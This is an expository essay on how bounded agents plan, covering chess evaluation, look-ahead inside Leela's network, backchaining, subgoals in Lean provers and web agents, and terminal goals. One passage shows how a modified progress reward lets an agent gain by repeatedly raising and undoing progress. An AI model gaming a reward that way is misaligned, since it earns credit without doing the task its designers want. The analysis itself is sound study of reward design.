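A program's errors in judging positions do more harm when an opponent looks for them. Shannon pointed out that if a program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone who beats it once can repeat the game and win every time. He suggested choosing at random between moves with nearly equal scores. That stops exact repetition, but an opponent can still exploit a weakness that appears in many positions, such as overvaluing pawns.

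### Learned scores

For decades programmers wrote and adjusted evaluation functions by hand. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learns its own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network takes a position s and returns a probability for each move and a number v, which estimates the result of the game:

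v ≈ E[z | s],

where z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², the squared error of its estimate, for the positions that occurred. It also moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured.

AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, then a leading program with a hand-made evaluation, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, but made up for this by better judging which positions mattered and how good they were.

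A learned estimate of the chance of winning is easier to interpret than a count of pawns, because a hand-made score of +3 doesn't show how often White will win. Programmers can convert such scores into winning chances with a fitted curve. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) uses a curve that turns an advantage of one pawn into a 59% chance of winning, three pawns into 75% and nine pawns into 96%. The first pawn adds nine percentage points to an even position, while each of the last six adds less than four on average.

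Learning also works where people can't put their judgement into a formula. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no researcher wrote successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn them from recorded games or self-play. In chess, learned and hand-made scores are no longer as distinct as they were. Stockfish 16 uses a neural network that its developers trained on the estimates of an earlier version with human heuristics, as Ruoss and colleagues explain.

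Search can still improve play when a program has a good estimate of a position's value. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. When the programs used only their value estimates to compare the positions one move ahead, AlphaZero had a rating of 1992 and Leela 2418. With a search of 400 simulations per move, their ratings rose to 2470 and 2858. With gaps this large, the version with search should score over 90% against the version without it.

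### Solving the ending backwards

In some endings a program needs no estimates. Shannon noted that a player could in principle work backwards from the end of every possible game to find which positions are won. *Endgame tables* do this for positions with few pieces. A program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces and marks as lost those in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks as won every position with a move to a lost position, and as lost every position in which all moves lead to a win for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the unmarked positions are draws.

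King and rook against king allows at most 64 × 63 × 62 arrangements, which makes about 500,000 positions when we count whose turn it is. Each additional piece multiplies the number by up to about sixty. Complete tables exist for positions with seven pieces or fewer, but a full board has 32, so tables can't replace evaluation functions for most of the game.

Working backwards succeeds here because the program covers every possible end at once. It never has to guess which checkmate will occur.

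### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Some networks play well without explicit search, choosing each move in a single pass through the network. Ruoss and colleagues trained one on Stockfish's scores, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Its rating was 2895 in fast online games against people but only 2299 against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" level because nobody has tested them at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

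Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's move-choosing network also represents moves it might make later, though it could in principle rely entirely on positional judgement. They used about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single best line, that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not.

The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a version of the same puzzle with a small change that affected the best move. They then copied the values for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then gave the correct move a much lower probability, that square had held important information.

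The square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. Replacing its values in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, had an average effect of only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

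Two further tests support the same conclusion. One part of the network often passes information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Cutting that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same part. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple *probe*, a program that reads information from the network's internal values. It identified the square of the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

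This is good evidence that the network uses future moves in some positions, but it gives little indication of how often, because the researchers had picked puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead. Jenner told Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that the effects were large where they appeared but that some puzzles showed none. It is also unclear how the network looks ahead. It might work backward from an attractive future checkmate to a move that prepares it, or forward from a possible move to its likely consequences.

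*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, with weaker traces for later moves. In positions with two roughly equal lines, disrupting the later move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. The network therefore seems to take account of more than one line, though Cruz could not rule out elaborate pattern matching.

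### When positional judgement overrides a solution

Looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. In 87% of these, the correct move involved giving up material, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

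The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, so it had apparently found the solution and then dropped it. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers favoured moves that improved king safety or reduced the opponent's threats more strongly than earlier layers did. When they shifted the network's internal values away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected the network's answers to 519 and spoiled its answers to 129.

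A preference for safe moves is probably sound in most games. Puzzles are unusual because puzzle composers pick positions where a surprising move wins. When the preference leads to a mistake, explicit search can correct it. With enough search, Leela found the solutions that its network had dropped.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) examines a similar error in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper traces the error to the network overweighting defence around one of the pawns. This is a single position, though it is consistent with the larger study.

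All this work relies heavily on puzzles, and skill at puzzles differs from skill at chess, because a player who looks for a brilliant sacrifice on every move will find more of them but lose more games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a Leela network on puzzles alone, it improved at puzzles more than any other version they tried, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points.

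### Working back from victory

*Backchaining* means starting from the desired outcome and repeatedly asking what must come just before. Someone who wants colleagues to support a project may decide that she needs to give a presentation, that the presentation needs slides, and that the slides need figures. So she starts by collecting the figures. Every step clearly connects to the goal, and she wastes no time on unrelated slides.

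The same method would fail at the start of a chess game. A player could decide to checkmate with king and rook on the edge of the board, then ask how to get the opponent's king there, then how to reach an ending with a rook against a bare king, and so on. She would never work back to her first move. Even if she did, the opponent would soon make the plan useless. Good players instead build a general advantage and plan a particular checkmate only once the end is near. Shannon quotes the American master Reuben Fine, who called the idea that masters foresee everything "pure fantasy".

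Advocates of general advantage apply the same reasoning to strategy outside chess. A plan with many steps can fail at any of them. If each of twenty steps has a 90% chance of going as planned, the whole plan has about a 12% chance. An agent that commits to one such plan may also turn down opportunities that don't fit it, whereas resources and a good position are useful for many different plans.

The chess example makes backchaining look worse than it is, because a player doesn't have to start from one particular checkmate. She can start from checkmate in general, which requires that the enemy king have no safe squares and no defenders, so she has a reason to remove defenders and weaken the pawns around the king. She can also work backwards at a coarser level, from an attack on the king to control of the squares near it, without planning individual moves. A software company might work back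 from a profitable sale to a new release, and from the release to a bug it needs to fix today, while leaving next year's release unplanned.

### Japan's decisive battle

The Japanese navy's preparations for war with the United States are often cited as an example of backchaining that failed. Japan had defeated Russia in 1905 after destroying the Russian fleet at Tsushima, and its naval planners expected one great battle to decide the next war too. They worked backward from that battle to decide which ships to build and what tasks to assign. For example, they assigned submarines to wear down the American fleet before it arrived.

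Having settled on a decisive battle, the Japanese navy made little effort to attack American merchant shipping and protected its own poorly. American planners had held similar ideas. After the losses at Pearl Harbor, American forces advanced from island to island, gaining bases, and did not depend on any one battle.

This is weak evidence for the general claim, because the United States had far more industry and would probably have won even with a worse strategy. Japan's choice may also have been reasonable. If its aim was to keep the western powers from breaking up its empire, it had only four broad options, few enough for a planner to examine each one: persuade them, deter them, defeat their armies on land, or control the sea. If a long war against such a large economy was hopeless, an early decisive battle may have been the best of several poor options.

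The neglect of shipping looks more like a failure to consider other possibilities than a fault of planning backwards. A navy that planned forwards could have made the same mistake by thinking only about gunnery. Working backwards from defeat would have helped, because Japan imported most of its oil and losing the ships that carried it was one obvious way to be defeated. The example does support the warning about commitment, because the navy built its fleet around one route to victory and then had little to use on any other.

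### How many routes lead back

The strongest reply to the case for general advantage is that whether an agent can plan backward from a goal depends on how many routes lead to it, not on how far away it is. A chess game may last only an hour, but it can end in a vast number of checkmates, each of which can arise in many ways. Becoming a doctor takes about a decade, but a licence requires hospital training, which requires a medical degree, which requires admission to medical school, so a school pupil can trace the steps back to this year's chemistry class.

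The effect of the number of routes is easiest to see when an agent searches forwards from the present and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Korf's program found its macros this way. With b actions at each step and a goal d steps away, the method reduces the number of plans from about b^d to about 2 × b^(d/2).

That saving assumes one goal state and equally many routes in both directions. More generally, suppose there are g goal states, and c states from which one action leads to any given state. If the agent searches x steps forwards and the rest backwards, it examines about

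b^x + g × c^(d − x)

plans. With ten actions and a goal twelve steps away, the best split between the two searches gives:

| Goal states | Ways back from each state | Steps forwards | Steps backwards | Plans examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 million |
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 4 | 200 million |
| 1 million | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 billion |

The goal is equally far away in every row. When few routes lead back from the goal, the agent should do nearly all its planning backwards. When there are many routes or many acceptable goals, it should plan mostly forwards and use backward search for the last few steps. Planning is harder in chess because the opponent picks every other move. The player needs an answer to every reply, so a single line of play from the current position to checkmate is not enough.

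A planner working backward from a political goal often finds few routes at first and many further back. Someone who wants a smaller American defence budget can work back to a vote in Congress and the president's signature. There are many ways to win that vote and signature, because each politician listens to different people and responds to different arguments. A campaigner can sensibly plan backward as far as the vote and then build general support.

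The campaigner also needs to remember why she wanted a smaller budget. If her goal was to prevent wars, she may later find a better way to do that, and an organisation devoted to the budget may be hard to redirect. Contacts and money are easier to reuse, so it is safer to build those up while she is unsure which approach to take.

### What counts as an advantage

An agent that builds advantages still has to know what counts as an advantage. In chess, that knowledge comes from studying endings. By Shannon's material values, a player with two knights against a bare king is six points ahead, but two knights can't force checkmate, so the game should be a draw. A player with a single pawn is only one point ahead but often wins, because the pawn can become a queen. Someone who had never studied endings might exchange the pawn for a knight.

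The Tet Offensive of 1968 raises the same problem in war. North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces attacked cities across South Vietnam during a New Year truce. They suffered heavy losses and held almost none of what they took, so by the usual military measures they lost. But the attacks shocked the American public, and the United States eventually withdrew. If American planners had asked how South Vietnam could lose the war, they might have noticed that losing American public support was one of the few things that could decide it, and that they needed to protect that support.

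The attackers may not have worked this out. They had mainly hoped for an uprising in the South, which never came, and American support for the war had already been falling. Tet shows that a score based on casualties and territory can mislead, but it is poor evidence that planning backwards reliably finds a better one.

AlphaZero combines the two approaches. During a game, it looks for positions with a high estimated value rather than planning back from a particular checkmate. It learned to estimate value from the results of its training games, which Ruoss and colleagues count at about 44 million. Training passed each game's result back to the positions that led to it. Human players do something similar when they learn from their own and other people's finished games which lines of play tend to win.

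Few strategists have a record like that to learn from. Someone who wants to become president of the United States can study what earlier presidents did shortly before they won, but only about 45 people have held the office, and conditions have changed. In wars between major powers, or with a new technology, there may be no comparable cases. An agent without comparable cases can't learn from experience what counts as a general advantage, so it has more reason to work backwards from several possible endings and see which resources most of them require.

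## Subgoals in theorem provers and language-model agents

In formal mathematics, a program can immediately verify whether it has reached a subgoal, because a computer can check the proof of every intermediate statement. This makes it easier to measure how much subgoals help than in chess, where a player seldom knows for certain whether an advantage will lead to a win. Verification is also harder for an agent that carries out tasks on websites, because it must judge for itself whether it has reached each subgoal.

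### How Hilbert splits a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so a program can check that a theorem follows from some intermediate statements before proving any of them.

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, describe a system that uses this feature to plan proofs. It combines two language models. The *prover* specialises in writing Lean proofs, and the *reasoner* is a general-purpose model that is better at mathematics but worse at Lean. Given a theorem, Hilbert works as follows:

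1. The prover makes four attempts at a complete proof. If Lean accepts one, Hilbert stops.
2. Otherwise, the reasoner looks up relevant theorems, writes an informal proof, and turns it into a Lean sketch with "sorry" in every gap.
3. The reasoner restates each gap as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that these theorems together imply the original one.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each new theorem.
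5. If they all fail, the reasoner judges whether the theorem is true and provable as stated. If it isn't, Hilbert returns to step 2 and revises the sketch.
6. If the theorem seems true, the reasoner tries to write a short proof. If that fails too, Hilbert splits the theorem in the same way as the original, down to a maximum of five levels.

Suppose the theorem is that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is always divisible by 6. The sketch could leave two statements unproved, that the product is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from them, and the prover can then work on each one separately.

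Step 5 matters because a gap can be false even when the idea behind it is sound. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a − b + b = a is false whenever b is greater than a. Without the check, Hilbert could keep trying to prove something false. Hilbert still runs the prover before the check, because the prover costs less to run than the reasoner and a successful proof shows that the statement is true.

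### How much the splitting contributes

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner, Hilbert proved 99.2% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, which come mainly from school-level mathematics and competitions. It also solved 462 of the 660 problems (70%) in PutnamBench, a harder set from an undergraduate competition. These scores date from September 2025. By May 2026, another system, Seed-Prover 1.5, had solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026).

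On miniF2F, Varambally and colleagues compared Hilbert with two provers working alone:

| Prover | Alone, 4 attempts | Alone, 8,192 attempts | In Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 61.3% | 75.0% | 98.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 74.6% | 92.2% | 99.2% |

Much of Hilbert's improvement over four prover attempts could come from trying more often. Increasing the stronger prover's attempts from four to 8,192 raised its score by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 24.6 for Hilbert. Hilbert also makes many attempts, averaging 391 calls to this prover and 548 to the reasoner on problems it had to split. The hardest problems took up to 11,300 calls in total.

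Varambally and colleagues also limited how many levels deep Hilbert could split a problem. Hilbert solved 75% of miniF2F with no splitting, 98.4% with up to two levels and 98.7% with up to three, so the third level added only about one problem. The first jump overstates the effect of splitting, because the version with no splitting was just the prover making four attempts, without the reasoner.

Hilbert's results depended heavily on the reasoner. When the weaker model gpt-oss-120b replaced Gemini, Hilbert solved only 88 of the 660 PutnamBench problems. The prover alone had solved 86 of 644, with 184 attempts at each and a chance to correct its errors. Splitting these problems into intermediate steps therefore added almost nothing without a reasoner that could find good ones.

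Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong reasoner, solved only 49.1% of miniF2F when it wrote complete Lean proofs by itself, with 16,384 attempts per problem. Delta Prover, which has the same model split proofs and repair its errors, solved 95.9% with the same number of attempts. This comparison keeps the model and the number of attempts fixed, but it doesn't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of repair.

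An experiment by Tan comes closer to separating them, using a system inspired by Hilbert to prove that computer programs meet their specifications. With the same underlying model, the system solved 46.2% of a pilot set when it only repaired its proofs, and 69.2% when it also split the tasks and used more detailed feedback. On a larger set, splitting and repair solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Splitting probably explains a good part of Hilbert's success, but only when a capable model chooses the steps.

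### Why dividing a proof saves attempts

A *lemma* is a statement proved on the way to a theorem. In *Prover Agent*, Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a system that uses lemmas, and analyze how many attempts the lemmas save.

Suppose a proof has m steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability p^m, so a direct proof takes about p^(−m) attempts on average. If lemmas divide the steps into groups, the largest of which has s steps, the number of attempts is roughly proportional to p^(−s).

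If p = 0.1 and m = 6, a direct proof takes a million attempts on average. With three lemmas of two steps each, each lemma takes 100 attempts on average, for a total of 300. The model also has to combine the lemmas into a final proof, which takes two more attempts on average if half of them succeed. To be 95% sure of success, the model would need about three million attempts without lemmas and about 1,200 with them, plus a few to combine the lemmas.

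The proof should be divided into lemmas as evenly as possible, because the longest lemma accounts for most of the attempts, just as the longest leg accounts for most of an ordinary search. If one lemma had four steps and the other two had one each, the three would take 10,000 + 10 + 10 = 10,020 attempts. Baba and colleagues prove that lemmas of equal difficulty are best.

Lemmas waste attempts when the steps are easy. If p = 0.9, a direct proof of six steps takes 1.9 attempts on average, while proving the three lemmas takes 3.7, not counting attempts to combine them. If combining them takes exactly one attempt, lemmas save work only when p is below about 0.73. It therefore makes sense to try a direct proof first, as Prover Agent and Hilbert do.

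The steps may well not succeed independently. A model that has found the right approach will probably get many steps right, and one that has misunderstood the problem may get them all wrong. In an extreme case, a model could get every step right in one attempt out of ten and every step wrong in the other nine. Each step would still have p = 0.1, but a direct proof would take 10 attempts on average, while proving three lemmas separately would take 30.

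The analysis also treats every new attempt as equally likely to succeed. If a proof needs a technique the model can't produce, a thousand attempts may all fail. In Baba and colleagues' tests, the success rate levelled off after about 80 attempts when the model could not learn from its errors. The formula also omits the work of finding useful lemmas and the attempts wasted on false ones.

The measured gains were far smaller than those in the example. Prover Agent, which uses models of about eight billion parameters, solved 86.9% of miniF2F with up to 100 direct attempts per problem. Up to 160 more attempts at lemmas and new final proofs raised the score to 88.1%, or three more problems. On PutnamBench, lemmas raised the number solved from 20 to 25 out of 659, while the prover alone had solved 22 with slightly more attempts. These scores are from February 2026. Direct attempts had already solved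 the easier problems, so the lemmas were useful mainly on the hardest ones, where the model may also have had difficulty generating good lemmas.

### Lemmas that reveal a strategy

An agent needs some idea of how a proof will go before it can divide the proof into steps. Baba and colleagues also use lemmas to form that idea.

Suppose an agent must prove that n² + an is even for every natural number n and every odd number a. It can start with a = 1. Since n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers must be even, the product is even. For a = 3, the expression is n(n + 3), and again one factor must be even because the two differ by an odd number. The same argument works for n(n + a) with any odd a. The final proof doesn't need either special case, but the agent found the argument by working through them.

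Baba and colleagues give a lower bound for the average probability that one attempt at the final proof succeeds:

r × exp(−H₀ + I).

Here r is the lowest chance of completing the proof with the right strategy, H₀ is the entropy of the model's initial uncertainty about which strategy is right, and I is the information the lemmas provide about the right strategy. If eight strategies are equally likely at first, H₀ = ln 8 and the bound is r/8. If the lemmas always narrow the choice to two equally likely strategies, I = ln 4 and the bound rises to r/2.

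This bound assumes that the model draws the right conclusions from the lemmas, but special cases can mislead it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but equals 41² at n = 40.

Prover Agent failed to prove one problem directly. With a lemma covering the case n = 3, the model soon tried mathematical induction and completed the proof. In its closest attempt without lemmas, it also tried induction eventually but failed to work out the details. This is a single case, and another direct attempt might have succeeded.

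### Checklists for web agents

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, March 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on test websites that include a shop, a map, a discussion forum and the programming site GitLab. In 48.4% of its runs, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway, repeating the same action or a short cycle of actions.

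To help a language-model agent, Wang and colleagues had the model write a list of subgoals. For the task of opening the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the subgoals are to log in, go to the list, review the items and open the first one. At every step, the agent looks back over its actions and screenshots, ticks off the subgoals it has reached and decides what to do next.

With the checklist, the agent's success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, and the share of runs in which it got stuck fell to 39.9%. Success rose from 30.0% to 50.0% on GitLab but fell from 31.6% to 26.3% on the forum, where the difference was one task out of 19. Some of the overall gain may come from extra reasoning, since keeping the checklist makes the model reason more at each step, and success also rose when the model could reason more.

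### Rewarding progress during training

Wang and colleagues also used subgoals to train Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but most of this gain came from training without subgoals:

| Training on web tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then rewards for completed tasks | about 35% |
| Imitation, then rewards for completed tasks and for milestones | 43.0% |

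The milestones themselves therefore added about eight percentage points. They help because a single reward at the end of a long run does little to show which actions were useful.

To create the extra rewards, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write subgoals for each task and check when an agent reached them. They used these results to build a measure of progress that rises gradually between subgoals. If an agent reaches the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress is 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 3 and 2/3 at step 4. They trained a neural network to estimate progress from the current page and the agent's earlier actions, and rewarded the agent whenever the estimate rose.

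Rewards for progress can backfire, as with the marathon runner who could earn more by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. The remedy there was to reward each change in a number Φ(s), the *potential* of state s. *Potential-based reward shaping* extends this remedy to agents that value later rewards less. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps later counts γ^t times as much. Over a run of T steps through the states s₀, s₁, ..., s_T, the extra rewards add up to

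Σ γ^t × [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel out, as they did for the runner. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did along the way. From a given start, they change the score of every *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

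The extra rewards can still make learning faster because they arrive earlier. An agent that reaches the first subgoal gets feedback immediately, even if it later fails the task. Adding the extra rewards is equivalent to using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is.

Wang and colleagues depart from this rule in several ways. Where P(s) is the network's estimate of progress and α sets the size of the extra reward, they use

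α × [P(s′) − P(s)].

The factor α is harmless, since multiplying every potential by the same number gives another set of potentials. But omitting γ matters unless γ equals 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and the agent raises its progress from 0 to 0.5 and then undoes it. Under the standard rule, it earns 0.45 and then loses 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45, so its net gain is zero. Under the modified rule, it earns 0.5 and then loses 0.5, which is again discounted to 0.45. It therefore gains 0.05 and can repeat the cycle to gain more.

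Progress also ends at 1 in a successful run instead of returning to zero, so an agent that stops halfway keeps credit for what it has done. If α were large enough, the agent might do better by settling for guaranteed partial progress than by risking complete failure. Finally, the network keeps learning during training, so the potential of a given state can change.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the strict guarantee to get a signal that is practical to learn. The gain from milestones suggests that losing the guarantee did little harm on these tasks.

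### Is subgoal quality the bottleneck?

The subgoals for WebArena-Lite were useful but imperfect. In Wang and colleagues' validation, the agent succeeded in 79% of the runs in which it reached every subgoal. But it reached every subgoal in only 60% of its successful runs, so it often succeeded by a route that the subgoals didn't describe.

Researchers can find out how much better subgoals would help an agent by replacing its own subgoals with perfect ones, called *oracle subgoals*. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, June 2026) tests this on a small planner that predicts how its surroundings will change when it acts, so the results may not carry over to language-model agents.

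In one of Barbeau and colleagues' tests, a knight on a grid must follow an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon" without stepping into water, which ends the run. The planner normally predicts its own subgoals, but for comparison they gave it evenly spaced points along the true shortest path, which they recalculated at every step.

| Steps to the goal | Success with predicted subgoals | Success with oracle subgoals |
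|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 84% | 98% |
| 14 | 39% | 76% |
| 18 | 8% | 39% |

Oracle subgoals prevented nearly all the failures at 10 steps, but only about a third at 18 steps. Barbeau and colleagues suggest that subgoal quality is the main bottleneck at the longest distances, but their figures support this better at 14 steps than at 18, where the planner still failed 61% of the time with oracle subgoals. A similar planner, trained only to predict the results of single actions, succeeded 15% of the time at 18 steps with the same subgoals. Besides good subgoals, an agent needs to predict its actions' effects well enough to get from one subgoal to the next.

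Language-model agents can also have a reasonable plan and make little use of it. In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) tested this on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 25.6% of runs when it compared its situation with the final goal at every turn. Giving it a plan with four subgoals added only 1.9 percentage points. When it also had to identify its current subgoal and compare its situation with that, its success rate rose another 6.1 points to 33.6%.

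Some plans left out the essential step. For a task that involved melting a substance, the planner might write a subgoal like "change its state to liquid", which repeats the task without mentioning heat. Searching more plans didn't fix this, because the alternatives usually left out the same step. The agent succeeded in only 26.5% of runs with a planner that used up to 42 model calls to compare plans.

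A more direct remedy was to tell the planner to name the operation each task required. This raised GPT-4o's success on melting, freezing and similar tasks by up to 16.7 points. But with the simple planner, the instruction lowered the smaller model's success by 5.6 points, because that model couldn't turn the added rule into a correctly ordered plan.

The number of subgoals also needs to suit the task. Subgoals raised the smaller model's success rate from 0% to 55.6% on boiling tasks, where the order of steps matters, but lowered it from 66.7% to 53.3% on lifespan tasks. Jung and Jung plausibly suggest that the rate dropped because lifespan tasks take only two actions in order, while the planner always wrote four subgoals. Some of these groups contain as few as nine runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

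## Whether a bounded agent needs an explicit terminal goal

The people who ran the theorem provers and web agents gave them their final goals, and Shannon built checkmate into his chess program by giving the king 200 points. Ruoss and colleagues did not give their chess network checkmate as a goal. They trained it to predict another program's scores, and it plays well by picking each move from its predictions. Perhaps a bounded agent can manage without an explicit terminal goal if it has nearer goals and a good sense of which positions are better.

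### Three ways to have a goal

People may mean any of three things when they say that an agent has a terminal goal:

- The agent represents the goal in some form and consults it when it chooses. This is an *explicit* goal.
- The agent behaves as if it had the goal.
- The agent's designer, or the process that produced the agent, favoured agents that achieved the goal.

An agent can behave as if it had a goal without having an explicit one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for chess programs. An opponent who assumes the program wants to win can expect it to capture an undefended queen. Dennett recalls a programmer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description fitted the program's play, but the program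 contained no such rule. Its early queen moves came from other features of its design.

Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, but few organisms have that as a goal. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) offers a likely reason, which he presents as speculation. An organism whose only instinct was to replicate would be bad at replicating, and organisms that also want food, sex and survival leave more offspring. This fits what bounded agents need, since it is much easier for an animal to tell whether it is eating than whether it will have great-grandchildren.

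The dispute is mainly about explicit goals. Few people would deny that an agent that reliably does something useful came from a process that favoured that behaviour.

### The regress argument

The main argument that an agent needs a terminal goal has three premises:

1. An agent's intermediate goals sometimes conflict, and sometimes stop being useful.
2. To choose among them, or to drop one, the agent needs a standard.
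3. The standard can't be another intermediate goal, because the agent would need a further standard to judge that one, and so on without end.

The classic argument that an agent must aim at something for its own sake comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and "our desire would be empty and vain". He also suggests that knowing the chief good helps people in life, as a mark helps archers. This second point bears more directly on explicit goals, because an archer has to see the mark to aim at it.

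Even if the argument shows that each of an agent's goals serves some terminal goal, it doesn't show that they all serve the same one. An agent could want both to finish a novel and to see its children happy, with neither goal serving the other. When the two conflict, the agent again needs a standard for choosing between them.

Decision theory supplies a standard for choosing by assigning a utility to every outcome. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* defends a different standard, in which a person works out what a guiding goal requires by looking for the best fit among all her goals. For example, someone who wants a good career and a close family might settle on a kind of career that leaves her evenings free. Fit is a relation among her goals, so using it as a standard doesn't require a further goal above them.

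### Whether a score can choose

The premise that goals conflict and expire is hard to dispute, but an agent can often deal with both by looking only one link up the chain. The agent that wanted coffee for its caffeine could cancel the search once it had tea, without asking what the caffeine was for. Conflicts between goals on different chains are harder. If the traveller can afford either a map for finding the route or boots for walking on snow, she has to look further up the chain and compare their effects on something both serve, such as her chance of crossing the mountains.

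A learned evaluation can make this kind of comparison without any stated goal. Suppose a chess network must choose between winning a pawn and opening a line towards the enemy king. It estimates the result of the game at 0.2 after one move and 0.4 after the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the program plays the move with the higher estimate. The second premise holds here, since the agent needs a standard, but that standard is a learned way of scoring positions. The regress depends on the assumption that every standard is a goal that must be justified before the agent can act, and the program can act on a score without justifying it.

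AlphaZero learned its estimates from the results of its training games, so training used a goal even if the resulting network never uses one.

People also seem to manage without a tidy list of goals. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes the human mind as tracking its values in an ad hoc way. People seldom lose track of plans they devised themselves, but they often become confused when they talk about means and ends in the abstract. It seems an agent can pursue goals skillfully without being able to state them.

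A good score also can't just add up the agent's achievements. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that an event's instrumental value depends on what follows from it, so adding up such values may count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a house is worth 100 units to a couple. The deposit is valuable because it leads to the loan, and the loan because it leads to the house. If the couple counted 100 units for each, they would count 300 units for one house. An agent with a terminal goal can avoid this mistake by counting only the house. An agent without a terminal goal needs to evaluate whole situations, as a chess network does.

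### Dewey's ends-in-view

The philosopher John Dewey went further and denied that action needs any fixed final end. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he describes ends as *ends-in-view*, foreseen consequences that help an agent decide what to do now. A sailor steers by the stars without trying to reach them. He does try to reach the harbour, but he plans for it as the point where he will have to change what he is doing, because he will then need to unload, make repairs or prepare for the next voyage. On this view, all goals are intermediate, and Dewey calls them "endless ends".

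Dewey also reverses the usual order of goals and actions. He suggests that people first threw things and shot without any target, noticed that they liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make the activity more effective and more interesting. Similarly, he distinguishes the finished house from the idea of the house, which is a means of directing the building work. For a bounded agent, then, even an explicit terminal goal is partly a planning tool, and it is worth having only if consulting it improves what the agent does.

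One objection is that means are worthless unless something is valuable in itself. Dewey's reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, is that people can't judge an end until they know what reaching it involves. For example, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She decides that she no longer wants to go to the lake. Reaching the lake had seemed to be the fixed goal that guided her planning, but she gave it up while planning how to get there.

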